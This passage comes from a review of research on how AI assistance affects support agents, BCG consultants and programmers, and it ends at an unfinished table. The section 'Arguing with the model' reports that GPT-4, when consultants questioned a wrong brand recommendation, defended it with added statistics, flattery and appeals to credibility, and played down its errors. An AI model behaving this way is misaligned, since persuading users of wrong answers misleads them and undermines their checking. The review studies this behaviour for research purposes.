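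Mismatches are also a rough measure of error. A suggestion can correctly identify a refund request but propose the wrong remedy. An agent who accepts a mistaken diagnosis may also record it, so the error counts as a match. The data therefore cannot rule out that strong agents caught serious mistakes, but they provide little evidence that careful screening distinguished strong agents from weak ones.

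Agents in this job judged suggestions quickly. The weakest spent an average of 7.7 seconds on each decision and the strongest 6.4, in chats that lasted nearly eight minutes, so even slow checkers lost almost no time.

### Who gained at Alibaba

Access to the assistant cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 7.9 per cent and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It had no effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. Agents still had to follow the same company rules about what they could offer, so the assistant could improve the conversation without making more solutions available.

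The effect on ratings varied widely. The table divides agents into fifths by their ratings in the four weeks before the experiment.

| Agents by earlier rating | Chats in which they used a suggestion | Change in ratings of agents with the assistant | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | 25% | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | 22% | +0.14 | +0.08 |
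| Fourth fifth | 18% | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | 18% | −0.16 | −0.28 |

The estimates suggest that AI helped the weakest agents a great deal and harmed the strongest, but they probably overstate both effects. Customers rated only about 15 per cent of chats, so a few unlucky ratings could put an agent in the lowest fifth, and that agent's ratings could then recover without any help. Comparing agents with and without the assistant within each fifth would remove this effect. Ni and colleagues describe their estimates as such a comparison, but the regression they report allows for daily changes common to all agents and lists no separate trend for each fifth. The estimate for the lowest fifth is also almost identical to the raw rise in those agents' ratings. If it did come from a comparison within that fifth, the weakest agents without the assistant would have shown almost no recovery,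 which would be surprising in a group selected for low scores.

Some of the narrowing between weak and strong agents may still be real. The weakest agents' chats became 5.7 per cent shorter while the strongest agents' chats became no shorter, and chat length was not used to sort agents into these groups. The evidence from the software company is stronger because the gap between new and experienced agents also narrowed.

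### Why the best agents did slightly worse

The top agents at the software company were the most likely to recognise a poor suggestion, yet they adopted suggestions about as often as everyone else, and more often as the months passed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the suggestions distracted them, or offered an easy alternative to writing a better reply themselves.

Pay may have added to the temptation. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 per cent of a typical agent's pay, and the company awarded them for targets such as chats per hour. An agent who could send an adequate reply in seconds might reasonably decide not to spend another minute improving it. But bonuses could also depend on the share of problems solved, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not test whether pay had this effect because they had no data on individual pay.

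Correct advice could also have made the best agents worse. It reflected what successful agents usually wrote, and an outstanding agent might have written something better suited to the customer. The worked model leaves this out because it treats every draft as either right or wrong. To avoid the loss, a top agent would have needed to notice that they could improve on an acceptable reply, and then make the effort to do so. The loss would also matter to the company, which trains the assistant on these agents' conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no decline in the assistant's usefulness during their study but worry that later versions will have fewer original solutions to learn from.

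Ni and colleagues offer a different explanation for the decline among Alibaba's top agents, who used the assistant less than half as often as the weakest. Agents there handle several chats at once, and the researchers suspect that the assistant encouraged the strongest agents to start on other customers' problems while the first customer waited. They estimate that if these agents used it in every chat, their replies would be 9 per cent slower and the share of customers coming back within ten minutes would rise by 3.5 percentage points. They also estimate that time spent on other chats would rise by 27 per cent, but this result is only weakly significant. Like the ratings, these figures may be exaggerated, because agents who score unusually well for four weeks may also have been unusually attentive then. Ni and colleagues say the evidence is consistent with disrupted work but does not prove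 it.

When Alibaba surveyed 834 agents five months later, about 67 per cent said they tended to follow suggestions when they were busy, and only 9 per cent when work was light. That would mean agents relied on the assistant most when they had the least time to check it, but in the chat records they used suggestions slightly less when they had more chats open. Strong agents were also less enthusiastic, and about half of the 35 top-ranked agents who wrote comments raised concerns about accuracy.

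### Other early results, and a counterexample

Brynjolfsson and colleagues point to a similar narrowing of the gap between weaker and stronger performers in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and in Choi and Schwarcz's study of law students taking an exam. In both studies, people worked on set tasks and nobody had to act on the results, so a mistake the graders missed had no later consequences, whereas one in a contract or a letter to a client might. These studies show that AI can raise the grades weaker performers receive, but not that they can safely use it unsupervised.

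More recent findings from support and sales are mostly similar. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 support agents and more than 250,000 conversations. Suggested replies cut response times by 22 per cent on average and, by the researchers' estimate, by about 70 per cent for a brand-new agent. Agents also replied faster to customers with repeat complaints, but those customers' mood barely improved, because the cause was often something like a recurring delivery fault that a message could not fix. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025), which reports experiments in online retail, found larger gains for smaller and newer sellers and for less experienced shoppers.

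Two sales experiments are also exceptions. Temple University's *The impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) coaches on sales agents* describes an experiment by Xueming Luo and Marco Qin in which middle-ranked agents gained the most from an AI coach. In a telemarketing experiment with 40 agents and 3,144 potential customers, the strongest agents gained the most. A chatbot handled the scripted opening of sales calls and passed only serious prospects to the human agents (Temple University, 2025). With this help, agents successfully answered 2.33 times as many questions that the chatbot's training did not cover, and they nearly doubled their credit-card sales.

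*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) attributes the difference between weak and strong agents to the calls left after the chatbot had screened out uninterested customers. Weaker agents slowed down on this harder mix, while stronger agents kept their pace or improved. Unlike the support assistants, which helped with the difficult part of the job, this chatbot took over the easy part. The telemarketing agents did not have to judge suggested replies, so AI can favour stronger workers for reasons unrelated to how well they check its output.

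## What happened to consultants when the AI was wrong?

Researchers who studied customer support could only estimate how often the AI's advice was wrong. In a mid-2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consultancy, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave some consultants a case that the researchers knew the AI would get wrong. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) compares the work of 758 BCG consultants with and without GPT-4, the most capable model available during the experiment.

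The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to one of two arms. In one, 385 consultants developed a new shoe, from the first ideas to the press release. In the other, 373 advised a fictitious fashion company on which of its brands to invest in. Everyone first did a similar task without AI to measure their baseline skill. Within each arm, about a third of the consultants then worked without AI, a third had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 plus a short overview of how to write prompts, the instructions a user gives an AI. The consultants had good reason to try hard, because their effort counted towards annual bonuses and their supervisors learned who had finished in the top fifth.

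### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the term "jagged technological frontier" for the uneven boundary between tasks an AI does well and tasks that seem about as hard but that it does badly. People tend to guess how hard a task is for an AI from how hard it would be for a person. In 2023 those guesses were often wrong, because language models could generate good product ideas but made mistakes in basic arithmetic.

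With a jagged frontier, users can't tell from the task itself whether the AI is likely to be wrong, so they can't safely limit their checking to tasks that look hard. A consultant who has just received an excellent market analysis from the AI may trust its next answer just as much.

The finding that AI helps inside the frontier and harms outside it follows partly from how Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose their tasks. They tested tasks in advance, and chose shoe questions that GPT-4 answered well from simple instructions and a brand case that it got wrong. They could not know beforehand whether consultants would notice that GPT-4 was reliable on one and not the other.

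### Work that suited the AI

The shoe task had 18 questions, such as listing ten ideas for a neglected market or writing a memo to inspire employees. Graders who did not know who had used AI scored the answers from 1 to 10. Consultants without AI averaged 4.4, those with GPT-4 averaged 5.7, and those who also had the overview averaged 5.9. AI users answered more than 90 per cent of the questions, compared with 82 per cent for consultants without AI, and reached the last question about 20 minutes sooner.

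Editing the AI's work did not seem to help. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own account of the experiment, reports that answers tended to rank lower the further they departed from GPT-4's draft, by about 17 percentile points for each extra 10 per cent of divergence. Consultants who edited heavily may have started with worse drafts, so the editing itself may not have lowered their rankings. But the pattern fits the worked model, in which a user who rejects good drafts from a strong AI can lose the whole benefit of checking. Another drawback was that the ideas of AI users were 41 per cent less varied as a group. The scores could not reflect this because graders read one answer at a time.

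Weaker consultants appeared to gain the most. According to Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), those in the bottom half on the baseline task improved by 31 per cent with AI, and those in the top half by 11 per cent. (Candelon and colleagues give 43 and 17 per cent, the figures from 2023.)

These percentages compare AI users with their own scores on the earlier task about a new drink, not with consultants who had no AI. As with the Alibaba ratings, they may include some recovery from unlucky first scores. Across all the groups, a consultant who scored one point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the second, so much of the catching up may have had nothing to do with AI. The control group's scores could show how much, but the published comparison by skill covers only AI users.

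The spread of scores also gives little support for the idea that AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger consultants. Candelon and colleagues report that AI sharply reduced the variation between consultants, but they base this on grades that GPT-4 assigned. When people did the grading, the standard deviation was 0.45 without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4 and 0.52 with GPT-4 and the overview. Nearly everyone must have gained, since the average improvement was about three times the standard deviation without AI. It is less certain than the headline figures suggest that weaker consultants gained much more than stronger ones.

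### A case the AI got wrong

In the other arm, consultants had up to an hour to write a note to the chief executive of Kleding, a made-up company with brands for men, women and children. They had to name the brand with the most potential for revenue growth and suggest ways to improve it. They received notes from interviews with company insiders, along with a spreadsheet of each brand's finances.

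The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. In a similar hypothetical case, the figures might show one brand growing fastest, while a manager mentions in passing that the growth came from a single contract that has now ended. Anyone using only the spreadsheet would recommend the wrong brand.

BCG uses similar cases in its job interviews. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested and revised this one several times so that GPT-4 would fail if a consultant just pasted in the instructions and documents. Consultants could still reach the right answer by working it out themselves or guiding GPT-4 through the problem.

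| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the note, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Together, the two AI groups were right 65 per cent of the time, 19 percentage points below the control group. Candelon and colleagues report this gap as 23 per cent because they measure it as a share of the control group's success rate.

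### Able people who did not catch the error

The consultants who chose the wrong brand on GPT-4's advice did this type of work for a living, and had just finished a similar case about the same company without AI. GPT-4 was assigned at random, so about 85 per cent of the consultants who used it would presumably have solved the case alone. Roughly one in five AI users therefore could have got the right answer but failed because they relied too much on the AI.

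The worked model gives a rough estimate of how often consultants caught the AI's error. If the AI's draft is always wrong, a user succeeds only by catching the error (probability d) and then solving the case (probability s), so the success rate is d × s. With s at 84.5 per cent, the results imply a catch rate of about 84 per cent for consultants with GPT-4 and 71 per cent for those who also had the overview. These rates include consultants who never asked GPT-4 for a recommendation or who steered it to the right one. Most consultants avoided the error, but even the group with the 84 per cent catch rate did worse than consultants without AI.

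The consultants had the interviews in front of them and could have compared GPT-4's recommendation with the notes in minutes. They had time to do this, since the average AI user finished with about half of the hour unused. They also had little to gain by hurrying, because BCG doesn't count speed in its appraisals as long as work arrives by the deadline.

Ma and colleagues saw something similar among the few data experts who left most of their job to an agent, but the BCG experiment is far larger and has a control group. It shows that people who are able to check an AI's work don't always do it. If the benefit of AI assistance depended only on what users know, we would expect a much smaller loss.

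Many of the consultants who accepted GPT-4's answer told Candelon and colleagues in informal conversations that they found its reasons very convincing. Those reasons were poor evidence for the recommendation, because GPT-4 wrote them after it had made it. They read like an account of how GPT-4 had reached its conclusion, but they were closer to an argument for it.

### Training that may have backfired

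The consultants who received the overview had the worst results, although it included a warning. Candelon and colleagues describe the overview as a 30-minute course in which consultants learned good practice, saw an example and then tried GPT-4 on the case they had just finished. Those in the Kleding arm also saw how GPT-4 can fail at reasoning and were cautioned against relying on it heavily for such problems.

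But the gap between the two AI groups, 70.6 per cent without training and 60.0 per cent with it, could be due to chance. If the training had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear in 8 to 10 per cent of such experiments. The evidence is stronger that half an hour of training did not solve the problem than that it made things worse.

If the harm was real, overconfidence might explain it, as Candelon and colleagues suggest. Consultants who had just learned to use the tool may have felt they could handle it. They also finished almost five minutes sooner than the other AI users, which left less time for reading the interviews. In the shoe arm, the same kind of course slightly improved the answers, and consultants who took it kept more of GPT-4's wording. Learning to get better drafts from an AI helps when the drafts are sound, but noticing that a draft is wrong is a different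 skill. Anand and Idan's measure, which predicted who gained from AI, combined the two skills. The BCG results are a reason to measure them separately.

### Wrong answers that read well

AI made the recommendations worse but the notes better argued. Graders who had not been told the right brand scored each note on how clear its argument was and how well its points were supported. Notes written with GPT-4 scored 18 per cent higher than those written without it, and notes by consultants who also had the overview scored 25 per cent higher. Writing a persuasive note is a task inside the frontier, so the Kleding case included tasks on both sides of it.

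Coherence also improved among notes that recommended the wrong brand. In the control group, which worked without AI, these notes averaged 5.3 for coherence, and notes that recommended the right brand averaged 6.0. Adding the estimated effect of AI gives a score of about 7 for a typical AI user's note recommending the wrong brand, roughly a point higher than the control group's average for the right brand. This estimate is rough because only about 20 consultants in the control group chose the wrong brand.

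Suppose a senior partner has time to check only a few of the consultants' notes closely and picks the ones that seem badly argued. If no one used AI, she would catch slightly more wrong recommendations than if she picked notes at random. If only some consultants used AI, she might question a correct but plainly written note and approve a polished one that was wrong. The experiment didn't test this directly, because the graders scored the arguments and weren't looking for mistakes. A partner who knew the client might see the error immediately, however well written the note was.

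### Did weaker consultants suffer more?

If the hypothesis is right, AI should have done less harm to consultants who are better at this kind of case. Dell'Acqua and colleagues do not estimate the harm separately for stronger and weaker consultants. They report that those who had solved the first case were about 11 percentage points more likely to solve the second, and that those with a year or less at BCG were about 12 points less likely. These figures combine consultants with and without AI, so they could be the same even if AI had harmed everyone equally.

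Candelon and colleagues report that GPT-4 hurt the performance of consultants at every level of baseline skill and tended to hurt weaker ones more. The top performers did 17 per cent worse with AI, while consultants as a whole did 23 per cent worse.

In the worked model, when the AI is always wrong, the proportional loss equals the share of errors the user misses. On that reading, the top performers caught about 83 per cent of the errors and the average consultant about 77 per cent. The difference is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but it is small, and Candelon and colleagues give no margin of error for it. All of these consultants would count as highly skilled in most workplaces, so a wider range of people might show a larger difference.

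### Arguing with the model

Some consultants did question GPT-4's answer. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a follow-up by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and others, who studied the chat records of 72 BCG consultants as they tried to validate GPT-4's output on the brand case. Many of the consultants' 4,339 prompts asked for clarification or justification.

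GPT-4's replies seldom helped when consultants questioned its recommendation. The first reply typically added more statistics in support of it. If the consultant pressed further, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. After still more questions, they included a wider mix of appeals to the model's credibility, logic and its rapport with the user. Some replies acknowledged small errors but described them as minor. Randazzo and colleagues call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

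Asking GPT-4 about its answer is a useful check only if the reply depends on whether the answer is right. If GPT-4 gives a confident defence either way, the user learns nothing and may become more certain of a wrong answer. A model reviewing its own answer in the same conversation is an extreme case of the shared blind spots that worry Catalini and colleagues. Rereading the interviews would have been a better check because they did not depend on anything GPT-4 had written.

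How consultants divided the work with the AI may also have mattered. The researchers identified three styles (Fortune, 2026). "Self-automators" handed most of the job to the AI, "cyborgs" worked back and forth with it throughout, and "centaurs" did the analysis themselves and used AI for selected parts. Cyborgs sometimes asked GPT-4 to check its own work and then accepted its justification of a wrong answer. Centaurs avoided being misled because they kept control of the analysis. For example, a centaur might choose the brand and then ask GPT-4 to draft the note, which would leave no AI recommendation to check. But consultants chose their own style, and those who preferred to do the analysis themselves may have been better at it.

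Downes, a critic of the persuasion study, objects that it used a 2023 model and doubts that the case has one correct answer. He also argues that language models imitate how people respond when asked to validate an answer, and that a business student might also defend an approach against a professor's judgement. His doubt about the answer seems overstated. Almost 85 per cent of consultants working alone chose the same brand out of three, which would be unlikely if the documents supported the others equally well. But the consultants had all passed BCG's selection process, and the answer is correct by BCG's standards. A real chief executive could not look up the answer, and might wait years to learn whether the investment had paid off.

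His point about imitation doesn't make the replies safer to rely on, because a student who defends a wrong answer is also a poor judge of it. We also can't tell from the records how many wrong recommendations the replies caused, since Randazzo and colleagues did not assign consultants at random to challenge GPT-4. Some consultants may have kept their own view despite the replies, and others may have agreed with GPT-4 from the start.

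### One case and an old model

The experiment included only one task outside the frontier, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 would fail at it. The result shows what can happen when the AI is wrong, but not how often it is wrong in ordinary consulting. The loss on this task also can't be subtracted from the gain on tasks inside the frontier, because the loss was measured in correct answers and the gain in grades. To know whether GPT-4 helped its consultants overall, a firm would also need to know how many of their tasks resembled the Kleding case and how much harm a wrong recommendation did.

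The consultants were early in their careers, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that experienced managers might respond differently. ChatGPT had been public for about half a year, so few of the consultants can have had much practice at spotting its mistakes. With more experience, people may check more because AI has misled them a few times, or check less because they have grown used to systems that are usually right.

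GPT-4 is now far behind the best models. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model may be able to do tasks that earlier ones couldn't, and in 2023 Candelon and colleagues expected this to happen soon. A current model might well connect the interviews with the spreadsheet, in which case consultants who accepted its answer would do better than those who worked alone. The 60 and 70.6 per cent figures therefore apply to one model on one case, not to how AI affects consulting today.

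How people treat a fluent wrong answer may change more slowly than the models do, but that also needs testing. Repeating the experiment would require a new case that a current model gets wrong and that most junior consultants can solve in under an hour. Finding one took several rounds of testing in 2023 and has probably become harder since. The mistakes that models still make may increasingly be ones that the consultants would also make on their own.

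## Do experienced or inexperienced programmers gain more from AI?

A consultant who doubts an AI's recommendation has to think the problem through again, but a programmer can run the code and see what happens. That should make programming a good test of how much a user's own skill at checking matters. Studies of programmers, using trials and records of everyday work, have produced conflicting results. Some found that beginners gained most from AI, others found that only experienced programmers gained, and in one trial AI slowed experts down.

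The tools also changed while researchers were studying them. MIT Sloan describes three kinds. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, a "sync" agent writes and edits code while the programmer works alongside it, and an "async" agent takes an assignment and works on it alone. Chat tools such as ChatGPT, whose users ask for code and copy it over, came between autocomplete and agents. In data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, autocomplete raised coding activity by 40 per cent. Adding sync agents brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding async agents to 180 per cent. *Writing vs shipping code* finds that such gains have only partly turned into shipped software. These averages don't show who gained, but users of agents may have to judge a whole program rather than the few lines at a time that autocomplete suggests.

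### Autocomplete

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues reported the first controlled experiment on the subject in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers, most of them in India and Pakistan, and randomly gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot, an early autocomplete tool. All the programmers had to write a simple web server as fast as possible, and their pay depended on their speed, up to $160. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot, or for its owner, Microsoft.

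Programmers with Copilot finished in 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for those without it, a reduction of 55.8 per cent. Only 35 people in each group finished, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 89 per cent. Less experienced programmers seemed to gain more. Each extra year of professional coding was associated with about eight fewer minutes saved, although chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 6 per cent of the time. Older programmers also gained more than younger ones, so the benefit did not simply go to juniors.

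Participants could see the twelve tests that decided whether their server worked, and could run them as often as they liked. A beginner who accepted a faulty suggestion would soon see a test fail. The hypothesis predicts little advantage here for people who are good at checking, because the researchers had supplied the checks. Peng and colleagues did not examine the quality of the code, so a flaw that the tests missed, such as a security hole, did not affect anyone's result.

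Larger experiments inside companies found a smaller gain but a similar split by experience. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (*Management Science*, 2026) gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Across 4,867 developers, access raised the number of completed tasks by about 26 per cent, according to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), and the less experienced gained most. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes those who gained more as having short tenure, but someone new to a company may have programmed for decades.

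These developers were doing their ordinary work, presumably without ready-made tests for every task, so their result is harder to explain with the hypothesis than the Copilot trial's. Perhaps the suggestions were short enough for newcomers to judge, or colleagues caught the mistakes. Newcomers may also have gained the most because they had the most room to improve. A count of completed tasks isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

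### Everyday work on GitHub

Daniotti et al. (2026, *Science*) reached the opposite conclusion using existing records of developers' work, not an experiment. They collected more than 30 million code contributions, known as commits, that 160,097 developers in six countries made to open-source projects between 2019 and 2024. The projects all used the programming language Python, and anyone can read their code.

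Developers seldom label AI-written code, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognise it in functions, which are short, self-contained blocks of code. For human examples, they used functions from 2018, before capable AI tools existed, and some newer ones. To create AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a function from the description. Because the two functions in each pair did roughly the same job, the classifier had to learn differences in how people and AI systems write code. Given one human function and one AI function it had not seen before, it would identify the AI's about 96 per cent of the time.

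By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. Developers who had just joined GitHub used it for 37 per cent of their code, and the most experienced used it for 27 per cent. Daniotti et al. estimated the effect on output by comparing each American developer's commits across quarters. Going from no AI use to the 29 per cent average was associated with 3.6 per cent more commits overall and 6.2 per cent more among senior developers. Early-career developers used AI more but showed no statistically significant gain. Developers also began using more new combinations of libraries (ready-made packages of code), and senior developers accounted for nearly all of that increase.

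This is weaker evidence than a trial because the developers chose when to use AI. Someone who starts an exciting new project may write more code that quarter and also use AI more often, and the increase would look like an effect of the AI. In a draft of the study titled *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their design is "not optimized for identifying causal effects". They did run a useful check, which found that in the years before AI coding tools existed, functions the classifier wrongly marked as AI-written did not predict how much a developer produced.

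The classifier's errors also tend to make the estimated gains too small. If it misclassified beginners' code more often than experts' code, those errors could hide a real gain among beginners. And finding a clear effect in one group and an unclear effect in another does not by itself prove that the groups differ.

Daniotti et al. suggest that senior developers gain more because they are quicker to interpret AI-generated code and spot mistakes in it. This is close to the hypothesis, but they did not measure how many mistakes anyone spotted. The study they cite in support found that AI allowed senior developers to spend less time on coordination and more on coding, which could happen even if they were no better at checking code. Beginners might well use AI heavily without making more commits because they accept bad code, but they might also be using it to finish the same work in less time,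 which commits don't measure.

### A trial with experts

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, ran the next trial with developers who should have been unusually good at checking AI output. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

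The developers listed 246 real jobs, such as bug fixes, which took two hours on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each job. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and an early agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out that this agent had limited abilities and that the developers worked with it interactively, so the trial is weak evidence about agents that work alone.

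Jobs took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers chose the jobs before the coin flip, so they could not appear more productive by splitting their work into smaller pieces once they had AI, as they could in studies that count commits or completed tasks.

The developers did check the AI's work. Becker and colleagues report that the developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions, and that most said they made major changes to clean up its code. The finished work was of similar quality with and without AI. The developers spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. On a job that takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, that is about 11 minutes, so checking alone does not account for the 19 extra minutes. Writing prompts and waiting for replies also took time, and a developer who rejects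 a suggestion has wasted the time spent getting it.

The trial included no beginners, so it can't show who gains more. It does show that people who are good at checking AI output can still lose time by using AI. These developers resemble the expert in the worked model who maintains quality by rejecting a poor AI's drafts but loses time doing so. They knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add, and several said it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew better, but Becker and colleagues warn that comparisons within such a small sample are only suggestive.

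Practice with the tool might also have mattered. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* notes that the one developer who had used Cursor for more than 50 hours worked 38 per cent faster with AI. It also quotes the software engineer Simon Willison, who thinks the trial mainly shows that AI-assisted programming takes a long time to learn. But each developer did only about 15 jobs, some with AI and some without, so one person's result could easily be luck. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, and developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as the rest.

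### Felt speed and measured speed

The developers did not notice that AI was slowing them down. Before the trial they expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20 per cent. Outside economists and machine-learning experts predicted even larger cuts, of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

The developers predicted fairly well which jobs would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they were wrong about how AI would affect those times.

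People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. In the Copilot trial, programmers who had used the tool thought it had made them 35 per cent more productive, when it had cut their time by more than half. Programmers in the control group, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, gave the same average estimate of how much it would have helped them. In both trials, people who had used the AI gave much the same estimate as people who had not yet used it, so the users' estimates may have reflected what they expected of AI more than what happened when they used it.

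Lower effort may partly explain why METR's developers misjudged how long their work took. Some said that working with AI was less tiring, and easier work can feel faster. Becker and colleagues could not establish whether developers were knowingly trading speed for ease.

Surveys in which programmers report their own time savings are therefore poor evidence of who gains from AI. Being good at finding bugs also doesn't guarantee that a programmer can judge accurately how much the tool helps. These developers rejected most of the AI's suggestions but still believed it was saving them time.

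### When developers would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among programmers. It included ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18 per cent (margin of error: a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase) and the new developers' time by 4 per cent (a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

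METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the gain. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

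Suppose a developer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI would halve the time on five of them and make no difference to the others. If she submits only the other five to the trial, the trial will show no effect, even though AI would save her a quarter of her working time across all ten.

The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. People who ran agents found it hard to report their hours because they often worked on something else while they waited.

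In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate the size of the bias. TFD found a 6 per cent cut in time across the whole sample. The cut was 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, 5 per cent on other tasks, and 25 per cent for the developer who gained most. If half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and they resembled the ones that gained most, the overall cut would be about 20 per cent. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that lead to a high figure and gives no margins of error, but the true gain could be higher still if many of the missing tasks were like the one that shrinks from 20 hours to two.

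The second trial also had no beginners, as its participants had a median of ten years' experience. It does allow a rough test of Becker and colleagues' idea, from the first trial, that AI might help much more on small, new projects than on large, old ones. The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including more small and new ones, but their estimated gain was smaller than that of the returning developers. The margins of error overlap so much that this is weak evidence either way.

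### Why might experts accept more of an agent's code?

RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises a study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, who compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with eight that did not. After Cursor made its agent the default way of generating code, organisations with access merged 39 per cent more code into their projects' shared versions each week, relative to the others. Developers did not undo significantly more of these changes over the following six months, which suggests that the extra code was not obviously bad.

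That result is for whole organisations. Sarkar also measured how often individual developers accepted the agent's code. Those with 6.6 more years of work experience (one standard deviation) accepted it about 6 per cent more often.

Better checking would usually lead developers to accept less code, so it doesn't by itself explain why experts accept more. Suppose an agent gives two developers 100 drafts each, and 60 of each set are right. A developer who never checks accepts all 100, while one who checks perfectly accepts 60. Better checking would lead experts to accept more than beginners only if beginners reject many good drafts, perhaps because they can't follow the code. Otherwise, the experts must be getting better drafts or being less careful. They could get better drafts by describing the job more precisely or choosing jobs that suit the agent.

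Some evidence suggests that experienced developers instruct agents differently. Nearly two-thirds of the first messages in Sarkar's data asked the agent to write code, according to the software-management site LeadDev, but experienced developers were more likely than others to ask for a plan or an explanation. A developer who has settled on a plan will probably get a better draft, and can check it more easily by comparing it with the plan. Sarkar suggests that agents may shift programmers' work from typing code to "instructing and evaluating agents", two skills that are hard to separate in practice.

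Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compares how experts and novices fared in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read the transcripts and rated each user's expertise at the task. A session counted as a verified success if the user achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or code saved to the project.

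Novices reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users at intermediate level or above. In sessions with problems such as errors or failed tests, everyone's success rate was lower, but novices' rate fell proportionally more, to 4 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for experts. Novices also abandoned 19 per cent of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

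Anthropic calculated these rates by comparing sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, and it separated users in software jobs from the rest. So if experts choose easier or more suitable tasks, that probably explains only part of the gap. It could still contribute, because tasks of the same kind and value may differ in how well they suit an agent.

The data are less useful for separating the effects of good instructions and good checking, because the expertise rating combines them. Claude rated users on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. Asking for tests may raise a user's rating, and passing tests also count as evidence of success, so part of the gap may come from this overlap. On a looser measure that does not require evidence such as passing tests,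 novices achieved at least partial success in 77 per cent of sessions and more expert users in 91 to 92 per cent.

Expertise here means knowledge of the subject, not programming. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but tells Claude exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow, and catches the unusual case that the script gets wrong. The accountant can check the script's results without reading its code. People outside software jobs had verified success in 29 per cent of sessions that produced code, almost as often as people in software jobs (34 per cent). Managers did slightly better than software engineers, but Anthropic suspects this may only be because managers are more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied, which counts as evidence of success.

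Most of the difference was between novices and intermediate users, and experts did only a little better than intermediates. If the ability to check AI output partly explains this, a working knowledge of the subject may be enough to catch most of the mistakes that matter in these sessions.

None of this shows that experts gain more from the agent, because Anthropic has no data on how the same people would have done without it. Experts also finish more jobs than novices without AI. If the agent raised novices' success rate from 2 to 15 per cent and experts' from 25 to 30 per cent, novices would gain 13 points and experts only 5, even though experts would still succeed twice as often.

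Sarkar and Anthropic both studied drafts that users had requested themselves, so the drafts may have differed in quality before anyone checked them. An experiment could directly test how well beginners and experts check AI output by giving both groups the same AI-written code, with errors planted in some of it, and recording what they accept.

### Why the results differ

The studies used different tools and outcomes, and they also meant different things by experience.

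| Study | Tool | Meaning of experience | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
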